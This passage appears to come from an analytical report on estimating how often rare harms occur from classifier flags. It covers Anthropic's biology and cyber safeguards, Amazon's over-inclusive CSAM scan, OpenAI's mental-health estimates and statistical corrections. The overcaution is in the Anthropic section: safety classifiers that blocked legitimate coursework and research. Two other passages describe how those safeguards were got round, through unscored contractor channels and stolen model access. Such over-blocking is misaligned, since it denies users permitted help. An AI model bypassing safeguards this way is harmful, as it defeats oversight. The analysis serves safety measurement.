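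Anthropic's staggered rollout of the update would have allowed a further check. According to Anthropic's help page, the new classifier reached the Claude apps and the company's developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a while some customers had the new classifier and others had the old one. Suppose biology fallbacks fell by 85% in the first group and by 5% in the second over the same days. Without the update, fallbacks in the first group would probably have fallen by about 5% too, so the update itself cut them by about 84% (1 − 0.15/0.95). This comparison assumes that use would have changed similarly in both groups, which is doubtful when one includes students and the other consists mostly of businesses.

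Stored conversations would allow a longer comparison, but Anthropic keeps traffic from models of this class for only 30 days in almost all cases. By 7 August it could have run the new classifier over most of July's conversations but very few of June's. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also offered zero data retention to eligible business customers, and for traffic covered by that option it would have to compare classifiers as the requests come in.

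### Anthropic's reasons and the complaints

Anthropic defends the broad launch classifier as the quickest way to make the rest of Fable 5 available, since waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company also judged that missing a biological attack could be catastrophic, while blocking a homework question would only be frustrating. In terms of the threshold rule, it weighted misses so heavily that it accepted very low precision.

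Harmless and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers exploit this by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

The critics mainly complained that the safeguards made the model useless for whole fields. According to the outside test, tutoring, coursework help and discussion of scientific papers were largely unworkable in the affected subjects. A block in Claude Code also appeared as an error, and according to the study, one such error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. The Batch called on evaluators to report both the model's best score and how much of its ability users receive.

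Anthropic agreed that the false alarms were a problem, and the August update fixed many of them. But professional biologists gained little, because their requests are often the dual-use kind that still triggers the fallback. An 85% drop can therefore mean a large improvement for students and patients but almost no change for a drug researcher.

### Fable 5.1 and a new definition of misuse

Anthropic announced that its cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a rule change. In July, Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits or to test a system by attacking it still go to an Opus model.

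A request correctly flagged in July could therefore count as a false positive under the new rules. The announcement describes the 60% drop both as fewer interventions and as fewer false positives, which implies that the old blocks on vulnerability research were always mistakes. Suppose 30 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned vulnerability work that is now allowed. Dropping the rule would remove those 30, and the classifier's other improvements would have cut the remaining 70 to 40, a fall of 43%. The true split isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the 60% came from a better classifier.

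The new definition also changes prevalence, so a company has to apply the same rules to both periods to compare them.

The August and Fable 5.1 figures also use different units. They measure biology fallbacks and cyber interventions per session, so they can't be combined with the launch figure, which counts sessions with any fallback. If a long coding session used to produce ten interventions and now produces four, interventions per session have fallen by 60%, but the session still counts as one with a fallback.

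The product's design also affects the count of fallbacks, which can miss requests that the classifiers flagged or count one message twice. After a fallback in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If they do, the original message is still there and may trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead of causing a fallback. Developers using Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves.

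A flag can also come from something the user didn't write. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a harmless question can be flagged because of a page the model found. If Claude searched the web more often, flags could rise without any change in what people asked.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. As of September 2026, it did so for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories in which it reported its lowest false-positive rates. It said the charges were meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Charging should discourage repeated attempts, both by attackers testing wordings and by students who think the block was a mistake. Flags might fall in both cases, but the implications for safety would differ.

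Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, again with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programmes through which organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. As these organisations move to Mythos, Fable loses some of the customers most likely to trigger its classifiers with legitimate work. Its flag rate could drop even if Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged and no attackers stopped trying.

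### Traffic that no classifier scored

Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons never scored 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, both take that figure from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers its models pose.

Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since revised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

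Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent while the classifiers were off to find out what it had missed. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

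This is reassuring, but the review had two weaknesses. Staff read only flagged transcripts, so they couldn't find harmful ones that Sonnet had missed. They also sampled only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts. They found no clear misuse in those 30, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be misuse. The small sample matters because, by Anthropic's account, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. An attacker would have been hardest to notice in that group, where requests for dangerous information looked normal.

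Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It is more worried that there may be similar gaps it doesn't know about. A flag rate from Claude.ai couldn't have revealed this gap, because it would have been the same whether or not the contractors' conversations were being scored.

A classifier that scores a share *c* of all harmful conversations and flags a share *t* of those catches *c* · *t* of the total. The hypothetical service at setting A has 10,000 harmful conversations a month and a recall of 90%. If half of the harmful conversations move to a channel without a classifier, the service catches 45% of the 10,000 instead of 90%. Its flags drop by about 4%, from 108,900 to 104,400, which looks like a slight improvement. To notice the problem, the company would have to compare, for each channel, the number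 of conversations its classifier scored with the number that took place.

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. thezvi thinks that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak that gets through them. Recall measured on jailbreak prompts doesn't cover such bypasses.

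## Deployed systems: published figures for rare harms

Anthropic published percentage changes in its flags but not the counts behind them. Amazon reported more than a million flags, and almost all of them turned out to be false when it later had people check them.

### Amazon's scan of its training data

Amazon trains its AI models partly on images and videos from the public web. Some of that content is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so Amazon scans for it and removes what it finds before training. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police.

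In 2025 the scan turned up 1,098,047 possible cases, and Amazon reported all of them. Amazon (2026) told Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The scanner uses hash matching rather than a learned classifier. According to a Bloomberg investigation, which also ran as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, it compares hashes of web content with a database of known abuse images of real victims. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Some hashes match only identical copies, while perceptual hashes stay similar when somebody crops or compresses a picture. A company using perceptual hashes has to decide how similar two must be to count as a match. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive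 threshold", which produced many false positives.

Hash similarity plays the same role as a classifier's score, so the same arithmetic applies. The scanner's precision was 4,376 / 1,098,047, or 0.40%, which is one genuine item in every 251 flags. Unlike a classifier, the scanner detects only copies of images already in the database, so it would usually miss new abuse material, however lax the threshold.

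The false-positive rate depends on how much Amazon scanned. Amazon mentions "billions of pieces" of public content but gives no exact total, so the totals in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed items scanned | Flag rate | False-positive rate | Confirmed items per million scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.0549% | 0.0547% | 2.2 |
| 5 billion | 0.0220% | 0.0219% | 0.88 |
| 10 billion | 0.0110% | 0.0109% | 0.44 |

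Even with the smallest total, the scanner correctly passed more than 99.94% of harmless items. But genuine matches were so rare that it raised 250 false flags for every true one, a ratio that is the same for any total. To make half the flags correct and still find the same 4,376 items, Amazon would have had to cut the scanner's false-positive rate by a factor of about 250.

The last column is a minimum for how common known CSAM was in the scanned content. Amazon describes a review of the items it reported, but not of the billions that didn't match, so the scanner's recall is unknown. If it caught half of the known images, the true rate was twice as high. Similarly, if reviewers were wrong about one in 1,000 of the flags they rejected, they missed about 1,094 genuine items, and the confirmed count should be 25% higher.

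A lax threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because losing a million innocent pictures out of billions does a developer little harm, while training on abuse images could help a model produce more of them. But Amazon used the same flags to file reports, and false reports take up the time of people who look for abused children. The two uses called for different thresholds, or for a human check before anything went to NCMEC.

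Amazon already had people verifying hash matches in its photo storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025. The training-data scan produced 98% of the reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed that year, but only 17% of the 26,500 that Amazon now counts as confirmed.

### From flags to a reported surge

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies use it for several things, including AI-generated images, text prompts asking for such images, and real images found in training data. Amazon ticked it for its scan results.

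In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* notes that the headline announced that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the Times ran a correction the next day, but it said only that the total also included attempts to create such material. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* presented NCMEC's mid-year data in similar terms, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading rapidly.

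These accounts treated AI-related reports as reports of AI-generated images, though none of Amazon's were. They also treated automated matches as real abuse material. The first error would have remained even if every match had been correct, because the database held images of real children.

Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies and NCMEC about the form, suspected early on that the 380,000 reports might not mean 380,000 AI-generated images. Bloomberg's reporters found the explanation in January 2026. Pfefferkorn then asked NCMEC in a letter to replace the single checkbox with more specific options. In an introduction to the published letter, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

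NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed system but depended on what companies chose to submit. Amazon's reports had included neither the suspect file nor its hash, so NCMEC's analysts had nothing to check. They had learned about the false positives only the week before.

The large total stayed in use for several more months. In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* described a "sharp rise" to 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. It disclosed that 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained no actionable information, but didn't mention false positives. A reader could reasonably have assumed that Amazon had found a million real images and hadn't said where. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* repeated the 1.5 million figure in April.

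Amazon gave the 99.60% figure in a letter to Grassley dated 22 April. The figure became public on 1 June, when Grassley released the replies of eight companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Amazon, TikTok Send Youth Online Safety Reports to Senate* (2026).

One company's threshold could have this effect because the category was small. Amazon's scan accounted for about 73% of all AI-related reports in 2025, but only about 5% of the 21.3 million total reports in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its false positives would have been much harder to notice in the overall total.

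### What the retraction changed

In May 2026, NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)* still gave the 2025 total as 1.5 million. By August, NCMEC had changed the total to "more than 400,000" and removed the reference to Amazon's 1.1 million. This reduced the apparent growth since 2024 from about 22-fold to sixfold.

Even the sixfold figure may compare a 2025 count without false positives to a 2024 count that still includes them. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and the retraction covers only 2025. If those reports were all among the 67,000 AI-related ones for 2024, and nearly all were false, the corrected 2024 total would be about 36,000 and the growth elevenfold. Correcting only one year can therefore understate growth as well as overstate it.

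Even in the revised total, more than 200,000 reports don't contain enough information to show how AI was involved. There were 133,000 such reports in May, and NCMEC doesn't explain the increase on its page.

Many reports involving AI-generated CSAM remain once Amazon's false positives are excluded. NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 lists more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material, though in most of these they were using AI to alter or engage with an existing abuse file. NCMEC's staff have also labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023. Neither figure depends on Amazon's scanner. The breakdown is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts. In January, Pfefferkorn welcomed Bloomberg's findings as evidence that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very few, and the head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that AI-related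 reports from other companies came in "really, really small volumes".

The old number is still in use. A November index from Childlight, a child-safety institute, uses the revised total in one place but lists Amazon's 1.1 million reports in another, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight does warn that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

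### What Amazon's next count can show

Amazon has since added filters to reduce false positives. It also has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Both changes should lower the number of reports, regardless of any change in the amount of underlying material.

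Suppose Amazon scans as much content in 2026 as in 2025, finds the same share of the known images and reports only genuine ones. If the amount of abuse material on the web hasn't changed, the number of reports will fall from 1,098,047 to 4,376, a drop of 99.6%. If the amount has doubled, the number will be 8,752, still a drop of 99.2%. In both cases, someone who used reports to measure the amount of material would conclude that it had nearly disappeared.

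The new count should, however, reflect real changes much better. In 2025, a doubling of the material would have raised the count by only 0.4%, but with nearly perfect precision the same change would double it. The count would be useful only if Amazon also published how many items it scanned. Reports from its AI unit rose about 36-fold between 2024 and 2025, and without the number scanned, outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from a bigger scan rather than a laxer threshold.

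The filters might also discard genuine matches before a person sees them. Amazon could test this by running the filters on the 4,376 items it has already confirmed. If the filters removed 400 of those items, filtering alone would lower the confirmed count by about 9%.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published estimates for a different kind of rare event. It wanted to know how often users show signs of a mental-health crisis, and how well the chatbot responds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

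| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign, so adding them would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts more generally.

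News coverage soon turned the percentages into numbers of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Both figures assume about 800 million weekly users, so an error of 0.01 percentage points changes either count by 80,000. The 560,000 figure corresponds to 0.07%, which could represent anything from 520,000 to 600,000 people because of rounding.

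OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported numbers. In a footnote, it explained that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

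Axelsson's medical example used the same prevalence and a test that was right for 99% of healthy people. Even a test that is right for 99.99% of them produces about as many false positives as true ones. Among a million people, it might detect 99 of the 100 who have the disease and also flag about 100 who are healthy.

OpenAI's psychosis category is seven times as common as the disease, at 700 people per million users, but small differences in the false positive rate still change the flag rate substantially. Suppose a system detects 80% of those 700 people, or 560. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, it adds about 100 people and the flag rate is 0.066%. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, it adds about 500 and the flag rate is 0.106%, about 60% higher for the same population.

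Counting by user makes rare harms harder to measure. A person counts if any of their conversations during the week shows the signs, so each extra conversation is another chance of a false flag. If someone has 20 conversations a week and the system wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless ones, that person has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag each week, which is higher than the psychosis estimate. For the same reason, if people used ChatGPT more often, the share of users flagged could rise even if their mental health hadn't changed.

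OpenAI calls its figures estimates of prevalence, but it doesn't say whether they are raw flag rates or figures it has adjusted for classifier errors. If 0.07% is the raw flag rate, the true share could be much lower or higher. It would be about 0.02% if 25% of flags were correct and the classifier caught 90% of real cases, and about 0.16% if 90% of flags were correct but the classifier caught only 40% of real cases. If OpenAI has already adjusted the figure, 0.07% could be a good estimate, but outsiders would need the error rates to judge it.

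Even a perfect detector of warning signs would not diagnose illness. OpenAI carefully refers to "possible signs" and "potential suicidal planning". A novelist writing dialogue for a suicidal character may produce messages that closely resemble those of a person in danger. A headline about a million users in mental distress omits these qualifiers, much as coverage of Amazon's figures described AI-related reports as reports of AI-generated images.

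OpenAI also estimated that, in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, a new version of GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour 65% less often in recent traffic than the 15 August version. This figure measures the chatbot's answers rather than the number of people in crisis, but it can still depend on how the company selects conversations. Suppose 20 of 100 real crises get a poor answer. If a looser threshold adds 100 harmless conversations with no poor answers, the failure rate drops from 20% to 10% even though the chatbot is no better.

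Comparing models on a fixed set of difficult conversations avoids that problem. In such conversations about mental health, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across OpenAI's categories, clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

### Figures from 2026

OpenAI said in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. If OpenAI later reported a lower figure, such as 0.05%, readers would need to know whether it had used the same measurement system before treating the difference as a fall in distress.

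OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations but gives no new prevalence estimate. It reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Multiplying that by the October percentages gives 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The increases over 2025 would reflect only the larger number of users, because the calculation reuses the October percentages.

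OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). A rate for teenagers can't directly update a rate for users of all ages, because teenagers may differ from adults in how often they are in distress and in how they write about it. Differences in how they write could change a classifier's error rates.

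Independent researchers have made more progress on measuring how chatbots respond. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems from several companies. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Because the users were simulated, the researchers didn't need a classifier to find people in crisis in real traffic. The results can show how a chatbot treats suicidal users, but they can't be used to estimate how many such users it has.

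### Raw flags and undocumented estimates

Amazon and OpenAI disclosed different parts of the same calculation:

| | Amazon, 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 1,098,047 reports | 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users |
| Size of the scored group | "Billions", no exact total | Not given with the estimates |
| Threshold | "Over-inclusive", no value | Not given |
| Precision | 0.40%, after human review | Not given |
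| Recall | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI handled its first published figures better than Amazon handled its reports. OpenAI called its numbers estimates, explained why they were uncertain and warned against comparing them with later ones. Amazon sent unverified matches to a national reporting system without that context, and the public misread them for months.

But Amazon's figures are now easier to interpret. If its reviewers were right, the scanned content contained at least 4,376 known abuse images or videos. OpenAI's percentages don't give a similar minimum, because nobody outside the company knows how many users in the 0.07% were false positives, or whether OpenAI has already subtracted them. They don't give a maximum either, because the system may have missed many users in distress. Another company that published 0.03% for its chatbot might have fewer users in crisis, a stricter threshold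 or a narrower definition.

OpenAI's flags would be harder to review than Amazon's, because the conversations are private and clinicians may disagree about whether a few messages suggest psychosis, whereas a person can usually tell whether a picture matches one in a database. But the review wouldn't have to be large. Before it sent the first 380,000 reports, Amazon could have had people check a random 2,000 of its flags. They would have expected to find about eight genuine items, enough to show that precision was below 1%.

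## Statistical corrections: estimating prevalence from flags

If OpenAI's 0.07% was a raw flag rate, the company could have corrected it for the classifier's errors. Epidemiologists published a formula for this in 1978, because disease tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. The formula uses only the flag rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. But when harm is real but rare, slightly overestimating the false-positive rate can reduce the estimate to zero.

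### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The flag-rate equation says that *q* = *f* + *p* · (*t* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *t* − *f* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the rate at which the classifier would flag conversations if there were no harm. The denominator is how far the flag rate would rise if prevalence went from zero to 100%. For the invented month of 1,000 conversations, the formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true prevalence of 2%.

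The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies it to HIV tests from a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the same kind of test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from one error among 32 people.

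Machine-learning researchers call the same correction the adjusted count. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, wanted to track quantities such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month, and derived

harmful items = (flags − *f* × all items) / (*t* − *f*)

Others had derived the adjusted count earlier, according to *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates*. Forman tested it on 21 text-classification tasks, with 5% to 95% of items positive. Counting flags gave biased estimates of the positive share, and more training data didn't remove the bias. The adjusted count came close to the true share when there was enough training data.

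Forman also rejects choosing a threshold at which false alarms and misses cancel out, because they cancel at only one prevalence. The errors of Amazon's moderation service nearly cancelled out on a half-toxic test set, but the service would flag 8.3% of a set that was 1% toxic.

### Finding the false-positive rate

The correction is easiest when investigators have data from a period they know to be free of what they are trying to detect. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated how many research papers contain text written by language models. They ran their detectors on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, before such writing was common, and treated every detection as a false alarm. One method had false-positive rates of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. After a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each group, that method's prevalence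 estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for other papers.

Using the same false-positive rate for review papers and other papers would have distorted the comparison. Suppose a detector with perfect recall flagged 25% of review papers. The corrected share is 13.7% using the review papers' false-positive rate of 13.1%, but it would be 23.5% using the 1.9% rate from other papers.

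A chatbot company doesn't have a month of traffic that it knows is free of harm. If it measures *f* on ordinary traffic and treats every flag as false, as Anthropic's researchers did, the measured *f* equals the flag rate *q*, and the formula returns zero no matter how much harm there is. If it applies last month's *f* to this month's flags, it estimates only the increase in harm since last month. For example, if harm doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula would return 0.1%.

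### Using precision instead

The share of all conversations that the classifier correctly flags is *p* × *t*, and it is also the flag rate times the precision. Setting the two equal gives another version of the correction:

*p* = *q* × precision / recall

Setting A of the hypothetical service flags 1.089% of 10 million conversations, with a precision of 8.26% and a recall of 90%. Multiplying 1.089% by 8.26% and dividing by 90% gives 0.1%, the true prevalence.

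The two versions are algebraically identical, but precision changes with prevalence even when the classifier's error rates don't. Suppose the company measured precision once, when there were 10,000 harmful conversations a month, and kept using it:

| Harmful conversations | Flags | True precision | Estimate with the old precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0% | 9,183 |
| 10,000 | 108,900 | 8.3% | 10,000 |
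| 20,000 | 117,800 | 15.3% | 10,817 |

With precision and recall fixed, the estimate is the flag count times a constant. It would be more than 9,000 harmful conversations in a month that had none, and it would barely rise if the true number doubled.

Fresh labels solve this problem. If reviewers checked a random 1,000 of this month's flags, they would expect to find about 83 harmful conversations. Assuming 90% recall, the company could estimate that this month's traffic contained between about 7,900 and 12,100 harmful conversations. This method needs no false-positive rate, but it still depends on recall. If harmful users had found wording that cut recall to 45% and the company still assumed 90%, its estimate would be half the true number of harmful conversations.

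### How a tiny error ruins the estimate

Without fresh labels, the company has to subtract one small number from another that is almost the same size. In this table, the flag rate is 1.089% and recall is 90% throughout:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Harmful conversations in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 0.156% | 15,600 |
| 1.00% | 0.100% | 10,000 |
| 1.05% | 0.044% | 4,400 |
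| 1.10% | −0.012% | −1,200 |

Between the second row and the last, the assumed false-positive rate rises by just one false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations. Recall affects the estimate much less. If the company assumed 80% recall instead of 90%, its estimate would rise only from 0.100% to 0.113%.

The number of labels it takes to measure *f* well enough follows from the standard error of a measured share, √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of labelled harmless conversations. For a standard error of 0.01 percentage points,

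*n* = 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0001² = 990,000

The labelling would take one person about eight years of full-time work at a minute per conversation. The company would need about 3.8 million labels for a 95% margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimate that combines all the sampling errors:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *t*(1 − *t*)*p*²/*m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*t* − *f*)²

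Here *n* is the number of conversations the classifier scored, *m* is the number of labelled harmful conversations, and *r* is the number of labelled harmless ones. With 10 million scored conversations, 1,000 labelled harmful ones and 990,000 labelled harmless ones, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 0.077% to 0.123%. Sampling error in the estimated false-positive rate still accounts for 90% of the variance. With only 10,000 labelled harmless conversations, the interval would run from −0.12% to 0.32%.

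A classifier with fewer false alarms needs far fewer labels. Setting C has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so about 100,000 labelled harmless conversations would give the same standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Improving the classifier can therefore also make prevalence easier to estimate.

Forman replaces negative prevalence estimates with zero. That is sensible for a single count, but a company that does so every month and then averages the results will overestimate harm, because it removes the errors below zero and keeps the ones above. Displaying zero on a dashboard also hides a warning. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a negative estimate means that no prevalence could have produced the observed share of positives with the assumed error rates. The cause may be chance, or it may be a validation study that doesn't match the current population.

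### Which quantities stay the same

Every correction that uses old labels to estimate prevalence in new traffic assumes that something hasn't changed. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, sort the common methods by that assumption. In their calibration phase, people label a sample from a base dataset, and researchers use the labels to estimate how classifier scores relate to true labels. In the extrapolation phase, researchers have only the classifier's scores for a new dataset, so they assume that one part of that relationship still holds and let the rest change.

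One option is to reuse the error rates measured on earlier data. This assumes that the score distributions for harmful and harmless conversations each stay the same, though the proportions of the two may change. Rogan–Gladen relies on this assumption at a single threshold. The mixture model, which Forman also tested, relies on it across the whole range of scores. It is fitted by finding the mix of the harmful and harmless distributions that best matches the new scores.

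The other option is to reuse the calibration curve, which gives the share of conversations that are harmful at each score. This assumes that a conversation scoring 0.7 is as likely to be harmful as before, though there may be more or fewer such conversations. The prevalence estimate is then the average of the calibrated probabilities.

The choice of assumption can matter more than the amount of data. Suppose flags at setting A rise from 108,900 to 117,800. If the error rates are fixed, the number of harmful conversations has doubled to 20,000. If calibration is fixed, 8.26% of flagged conversations and 0.01% of the others are still harmful, so the number has risen only to about 10,700. Each estimate follows from its assumption, and the flag count alone can't show which assumption is right.

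Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A shopper who likes a product chooses words to express that opinion, so a change in the number of satisfied shoppers should not change the classifier's error rates. Whether other shoppers find the review helpful, however, depends on what it says. If reviews become longer or more polite, the link between those features and helpfulness may stay the same while the share of helpful reviews changes.

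Which assumption suits a safety classifier depends on what "harmful" means. If it means that the user intends harm, the intention comes before the text, and fixed error rates are the more natural assumption. If it means that the text falls in a forbidden category, regardless of who wrote it, the text determines the label. Fixed calibration is then more plausible, though it also requires that the mix of conversations sharing a score doesn't change.

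Forman considered only changes in the proportions of the two classes, and concluded that adding up calibrated probabilities cannot work. That is true of such changes, but not of every change in traffic.

### Wu and Resnick's tests

To see what happens when the assumption is wrong, Wu and Resnick simulated pairs of datasets with 20,000 items each. They kept either the error rates or the calibration curve the same within each pair, used a strong or a weak classifier, and labelled up to 2,000 items from the first dataset. They then estimated the prevalence in the second:

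| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming fixed error rates | Estimate assuming fixed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates under the right assumption. The wrong assumption put its estimates off by 36 to 65 percentage points, compared with a few points for the strong classifier. Wrongly assuming fixed calibration pulls estimates towards the old prevalence (20% in the first two rows), while wrongly assuming fixed error rates exaggerates changes in the scores.

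An error of a few percentage points is tolerable when 60% of items are positive, but it would be many times larger than a prevalence of 0.1%. The strong classifier's good results are therefore weak evidence that it can accurately estimate the prevalence of rare harms.

Wu and Resnick then estimated the weekly share of comments on news stories that were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. They scored the comments with Perspective and calibrated the scores on about 1,150 labelled comments per platform from August 2021. Their estimates were 12.93% for YouTube, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 7.75% for Reddit. The choice of assumption affected the weekly estimates much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, whether Twitter/X came out as more or less toxic than Reddit depended on that choice.

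In May 2022, Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. This may be part of the change that Pozzobon and colleagues found when they re-scored old text in 2023. Uncorrected estimates and those that assumed fixed error rates dropped at once. With a separate calibration curve for each version of Perspective, estimates rose slightly on two platforms and fell slightly on the third. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer fixed calibration for toxicity, since people were unlikely to have become more polite that same week and stayed that way. The argument has some force, but a method that pulls every estimate towards the old prevalence will look stable even if its assumption is false.

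They suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier as a stronger check. If the two classifiers agree under one assumption and disagree under the other, the first assumption is more plausible. A company could also label a second sample from newer traffic to see whether the error rates or the calibration curve had changed.

### Calibration within groups

Fixed calibration can fail when the mix of conversations that share a score changes. Suppose 10,000 conversations score 0.20, and 2,000 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. Of the 9,000 in English, 1,350 (15%) are harmful, and of the 1,000 in Hindi, 650 (65%) are. If Hindi grows to half of the conversations at that score, 40% will be harmful. Adding up these scores will then give only half the true number of harmful conversations, even though the harm rate within each language is the same as before.

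Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as on average. In the example, it would split the 0.20 into 0.15 for English and 0.65 for Hindi, and the sum would stay correct as the mix of languages changed.

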